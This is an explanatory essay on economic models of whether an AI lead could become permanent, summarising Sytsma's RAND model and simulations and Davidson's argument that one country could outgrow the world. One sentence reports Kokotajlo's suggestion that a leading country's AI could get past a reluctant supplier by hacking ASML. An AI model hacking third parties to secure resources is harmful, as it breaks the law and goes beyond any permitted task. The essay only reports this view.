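A leader in AI can spend the money it earns from its lead on more chips and data centres, and it can improve its systems by learning from their users. The follower earns less and has fewer users to learn from, so it could fall further behind even if it copied everything the leader published. If this feedback is strong enough, the lead might become permanent even without the leader automating AI research.

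*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models this idea mathematically. The title is Sytsma's term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot afford anything that would restore the balance in time to matter. The term concerns only income, and Sytsma takes no position on whether a much richer country could dominate others politically or militarily.

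### The three gaps

The model has two blocs, which can be single countries, and three gaps between them. The gaps are in technology quality (x), or how good each side's AI is; deployment (z), or how widely each economy uses it; and hardware (h), or the computing capacity available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much. Under exponential growth, a constant lag in time is a constant gap on this scale.

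After any head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

- Technology: dx/dt = λ₁ × x + β × min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = λ₂ × z + ρ × x − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = λ₃ × h + μ × y

The technology gap shrinks as knowledge spreads to the follower (a negative λ₁) and grows as the leader learns from the systems it runs (β). The deployment gap shrinks as the leader's market saturates and the follower imitates it (λ₂), and grows because better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). If the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, a lack of chips slows its deployment (τ). The hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds its own capacity (λ₃) and grows as the leader reinvests its extra income (μ).

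The income gap is y. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to profits, y = x + z.

Sytsma also considers the case where λ₁ is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion helps the follower. The technology gap then widens by itself.

### When the gap keeps growing

If hardware is plentiful, only the technology and deployment equations matter. Suppose that λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, and that the technology gap has reached the size at which learning and diffusion cancel out. Then x = β × z / |λ₁|. Putting this into the deployment equation gives

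dz/dt = (β × ρ / |λ₁| − |λ₂|) × z.

The gap grows if the bracket is positive, which means

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂.

A full analysis of the two equations gives the same condition. Learning from deployment, multiplied by the extra deployment that quality brings, must exceed the product of the two decay rates.

Two of Sytsma's illustrations fall on opposite sides of this threshold. In his "scaling wall", both gaps decay at 0.25 a year, with β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The feedback, βρ, is 0.005, which is less than the product of the decay rates, 0.0625, so the gap closes. In his "development flywheel", both gaps decay at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The feedback is 0.81, which exceeds the decay product of 0.04, so the gap grows. The figures in the table are for a leader that starts about 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, assuming hardware stays plentiful.

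| Year | Leader's income relative to the follower's, scaling wall | Leader's income relative to the follower's, flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 750 |

The flywheel ratio grows so fast because the equations make its logarithm grow exponentially. Here the logarithm doubles every year, so the ratio is squared every year.

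### How scarce hardware slows a leader and protects it

When the leader runs short of hardware, it can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It learns only from the systems it has the chips to run, and it gets more chips only by reinvesting. With fast investment, the income gap becomes x + h, and the gap grows if

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

Reinvestment is slow. Sytsma's range for μ stops at 0.1 a year, which he equates with spending 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure. In the flywheel example, a hardware shortage cuts the growth rate of the gap from 0.7 a year to about 0.15, so the gap, measured as a logarithm, takes four and a half years to double instead of one.

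A hardware shortage can reverse the outcome. In another of Sytsma's illustrations, all three gaps decay at 0.15 a year, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. The gap grows when hardware is plentiful, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but shrinks when hardware is scarce, because 0.010 is less than 0.015.

But if reinvestment is strong enough to meet the condition, the same shortage protects the leader. The follower can copy a model and still lack the data centres to run it widely, and its lower income keeps it from building them. If the leader earned 100 times as much as the follower and put 10 percent of its income into hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire income.

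Slow investment in other capital, such as factories, delays the growth of the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, this delay can't change whether the gap grows.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random and followed each economy for 20 years. He ran 4,000 simulations, split equally across four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two investment speeds (fast and slow). During the head start, each of the three gaps grew by up to 1 unit a year in the leader's favor. At the maximum rate, a two-year head start makes the leader about seven times as strong in each area.

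| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of research, and forecasts of automated AI research |
| λ₂, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λ₃, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, deployment from quality | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, reinvestment | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today, and wartime mobilisation |
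| τ, hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

| Head start (months) | Gap shrinks (percent of runs) | Reaches 100-fold, fast investment (percent) | Reaches 100-fold, slow investment (percent) |
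|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 to 24 | 46 | 39 |
| 6 | 20 to 22 | 53 | 45 |
| 12 | 20 to 21 | 57 | 46 |
| 24 | 20 to 22 | 62 | 58 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but didn't affect whether the gap grew or shrank, because neither condition for divergence includes the length of the head start. If Sytsma is right about the structure, the strength of the feedback matters more than whether a government's lead is three months or 24, since the gap can grow from a three-month lead when feedback is strong, while the advantage from a two-year lead fades when it is weak.

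In the remaining runs, roughly 28 percent of the total, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which hardly seems decisive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold threshold, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, so the technology gap reinforced itself. Another 80 got there mainly through reinvestment in hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because a leader whose deployment grows that fast usually runs out of hardware. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the threshold of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

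### Could the follower stop the leader?

Sytsma reran the cases in which the gap had reached 100-fold, this time having the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In one response, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more capacity. In the other, "ecosystem containment", it persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

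| Response | Strength | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology (percent) | Prevented, other cases (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumed that even the strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06 a year, when λ₁ can be as high as 0.5. The results in the right-hand column are also uncertain because they come from only about 80 runs.

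Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early and far fewer if it began late. The support is weaker in the other cases, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

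A real follower might also have no way to carry out denial. At present it is the United States, the leader, that restricts chips.

### How far to trust the model

About half of the runs ended with a 100-fold gap, but the probability of such a gap isn't necessarily one half, because Sytsma drew values uniformly from each range and says that several of the ranges are speculative. The range for λ₁ is −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws are positive, and with Sytsma's other ranges a positive λ₁ always makes the gap grow. The choice of range therefore ensured that the gap would grow in most runs. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of draws would have been positive.

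The remaining draws also tend towards divergence. The product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is usually larger than the product of two small decay rates, so about 86 percent of those draws would meet the condition for growth if hardware were always plentiful. Scarce hardware is the main reason that about a fifth of the runs converged.

The ceiling of 0.5 comes from a short calculation. Software improves by about 1.4 log units a year, and automated research might make this four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 units. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after diffusion:

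0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

Both fractions are largely assumptions. If half of the speedup stayed with the leader, the ceiling would be 1. The calculation also has a mismatch, because it gives the speed at which the gap widens, while λ₁ multiplies the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is exactly 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The ceiling also leaves out the fastest forecasts. At λ₁ = 0.5 and with no other feedback, the logarithm of the technology ratio takes 1.4 years to double. Progress is far faster in Davidson and Houlden's one-in-five case, where AI compresses more than ten years of progress into one. So Sytsma may overstate how common self-reinforcement is while understating its speed, and the two errors don't obviously cancel.

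The assumption of constant linear feedback probably matters most. In Sytsma's equations, diffusion depends on the logarithm of the technology ratio, so a follower at a hundredth of the leader's level learns only about seven times as fast as one at half. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the same follower learns 99 times as fast. If the technology gap reinforces itself at 0.5 a year and diffusion follows Nelson and Phelps with their c at 0.1, the technology ratio rises to about 14 and stops. With c at 0.88, the value that matches China's seven-month lag under a four-month doubling time, the gap never starts to grow. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but stay finite instead of growing forever.

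His model also doesn't easily produce a steady lag. Once the head start has faded, the gap shrinks to nothing or grows without limit unless the two sides of the condition are exactly equal, which is unlikely. China's fairly steady lag since 2023 would require a lasting American advantage, such as more compute, to balance diffusion. That could describe the present well, but the simulations don't include it.

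Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which it can't do today. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that deployment adds less to output while people still do much of the work. If AI supplied as much effective labour as people did, a 10 percent increase in deployment would raise total effective labour by about 5 percent, so feedback through deployment would have about half its full strength. He finds no general rule for whether this makes a decisive advantage more or less likely.

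The evidence on how quickly deployment gaps close is mixed. Sytsma based his range on smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 percent adoption in four years. But *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, notes that they took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa. The essay also cites research on 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. This finding supports Sytsma's decision to separate technology from deployment. It is less informative about China, which he considers good at large-scale deployment and which might gain an economic advantage without the best models.

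China has more room to catch up in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which uses a simulation built on other assumptions. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI is a tool that helps people work. Once AI agents produce goods and services on their own, growth depends mostly on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China accelerates.

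### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

The argument assumes AI that can do physical as well as mental work. A country can then use its output to make more workers, in the form of robots and AI systems, and those workers produce more output. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, output follows

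Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k sets the pace. The larger economy grows faster. If one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40, the larger one has 67 percent halfway to the date at which its output becomes infinite in the formula. It has 86 percent after nine tenths of that time and 98 percent after 99 hundredths.

The smaller bloc follows the same curve some time later, so its lag stays constant while its share of output collapses. As with automated research, it catches up once the leader reaches a ceiling. Davidson accepts this but replies that the leader could claim resources that nobody owns before then. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of the world's output when it became possible to collect the rest of that energy might take 90 percent of it too, and keep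 its share after others had matched its technology. Claiming these resources, rather than the growth itself, would make the lead permanent.

Davidson raises several objections himself. One is that countries trade, so the economy that matters is a whole trading bloc. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (That is roughly the share it would have if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, since a 25 percent share can't itself rise that much.) The United States and its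 allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chip production, for example, depends on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that the leader could separate its economy gradually, and that dominance would be worth a few slow weeks or months if output were doubling every year or faster.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. American AI would teach German workers to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks such a block is most likely if the United States and its allies together try to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small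 group seizes power and wants to dominate.

Kokotajlo disputed this in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. As in his 2019 essay, he argued that copying would speed up less than research, so a product would be obsolete before engineers elsewhere could reproduce it. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI too. The disagreement then depended on how good that AI would be, and Davidson conceded that a country whose AI was six months behind the frontier might well be too slow to catch up during an intelligence explosion.

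Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen when software progress ran out and everyone had equally good AI. By then the leader would need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose it starts with a quarter and has six months. To match the rest of the world, it must triple its capital while the others' doesn't grow, so its capital must double in less than four months. Davidson has estimated that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the leader would reach only 32 percent of the world's total. Kokotajlo expects faster doubling, and puts the chance at between 5 and 50 percent that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months.

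The requirement is much harder for a single company to meet. In Davidson's example, a company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the world has $400 trillion. The company needs nine doublings to pull ahead, so if it has nine months, its capital must double every month. Davidson considers this unlikely but not absurd.

Suppliers and governments could also take some of the leader's gains. ASML might refuse to work with the leader unless it got a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader's AI would find a way around this, by hacking ASML, buying it or bidding for its suppliers. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because such companies keep secrets in their employees' heads and on machines that aren't connected to the internet. Governments could tax whatever foreign companies produced within their borders.

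Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* disputes the growth theory behind forecasts of explosive growth, although it predicts that AI will accelerate progress considerably. AI experts predicted growth of roughly 5 percent a year in 2050 under a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth about 2.5 percent more output.

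Winter-Levy raised his point about nuclear deterrence here too. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it but replied that a country so far ahead in technology would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate.
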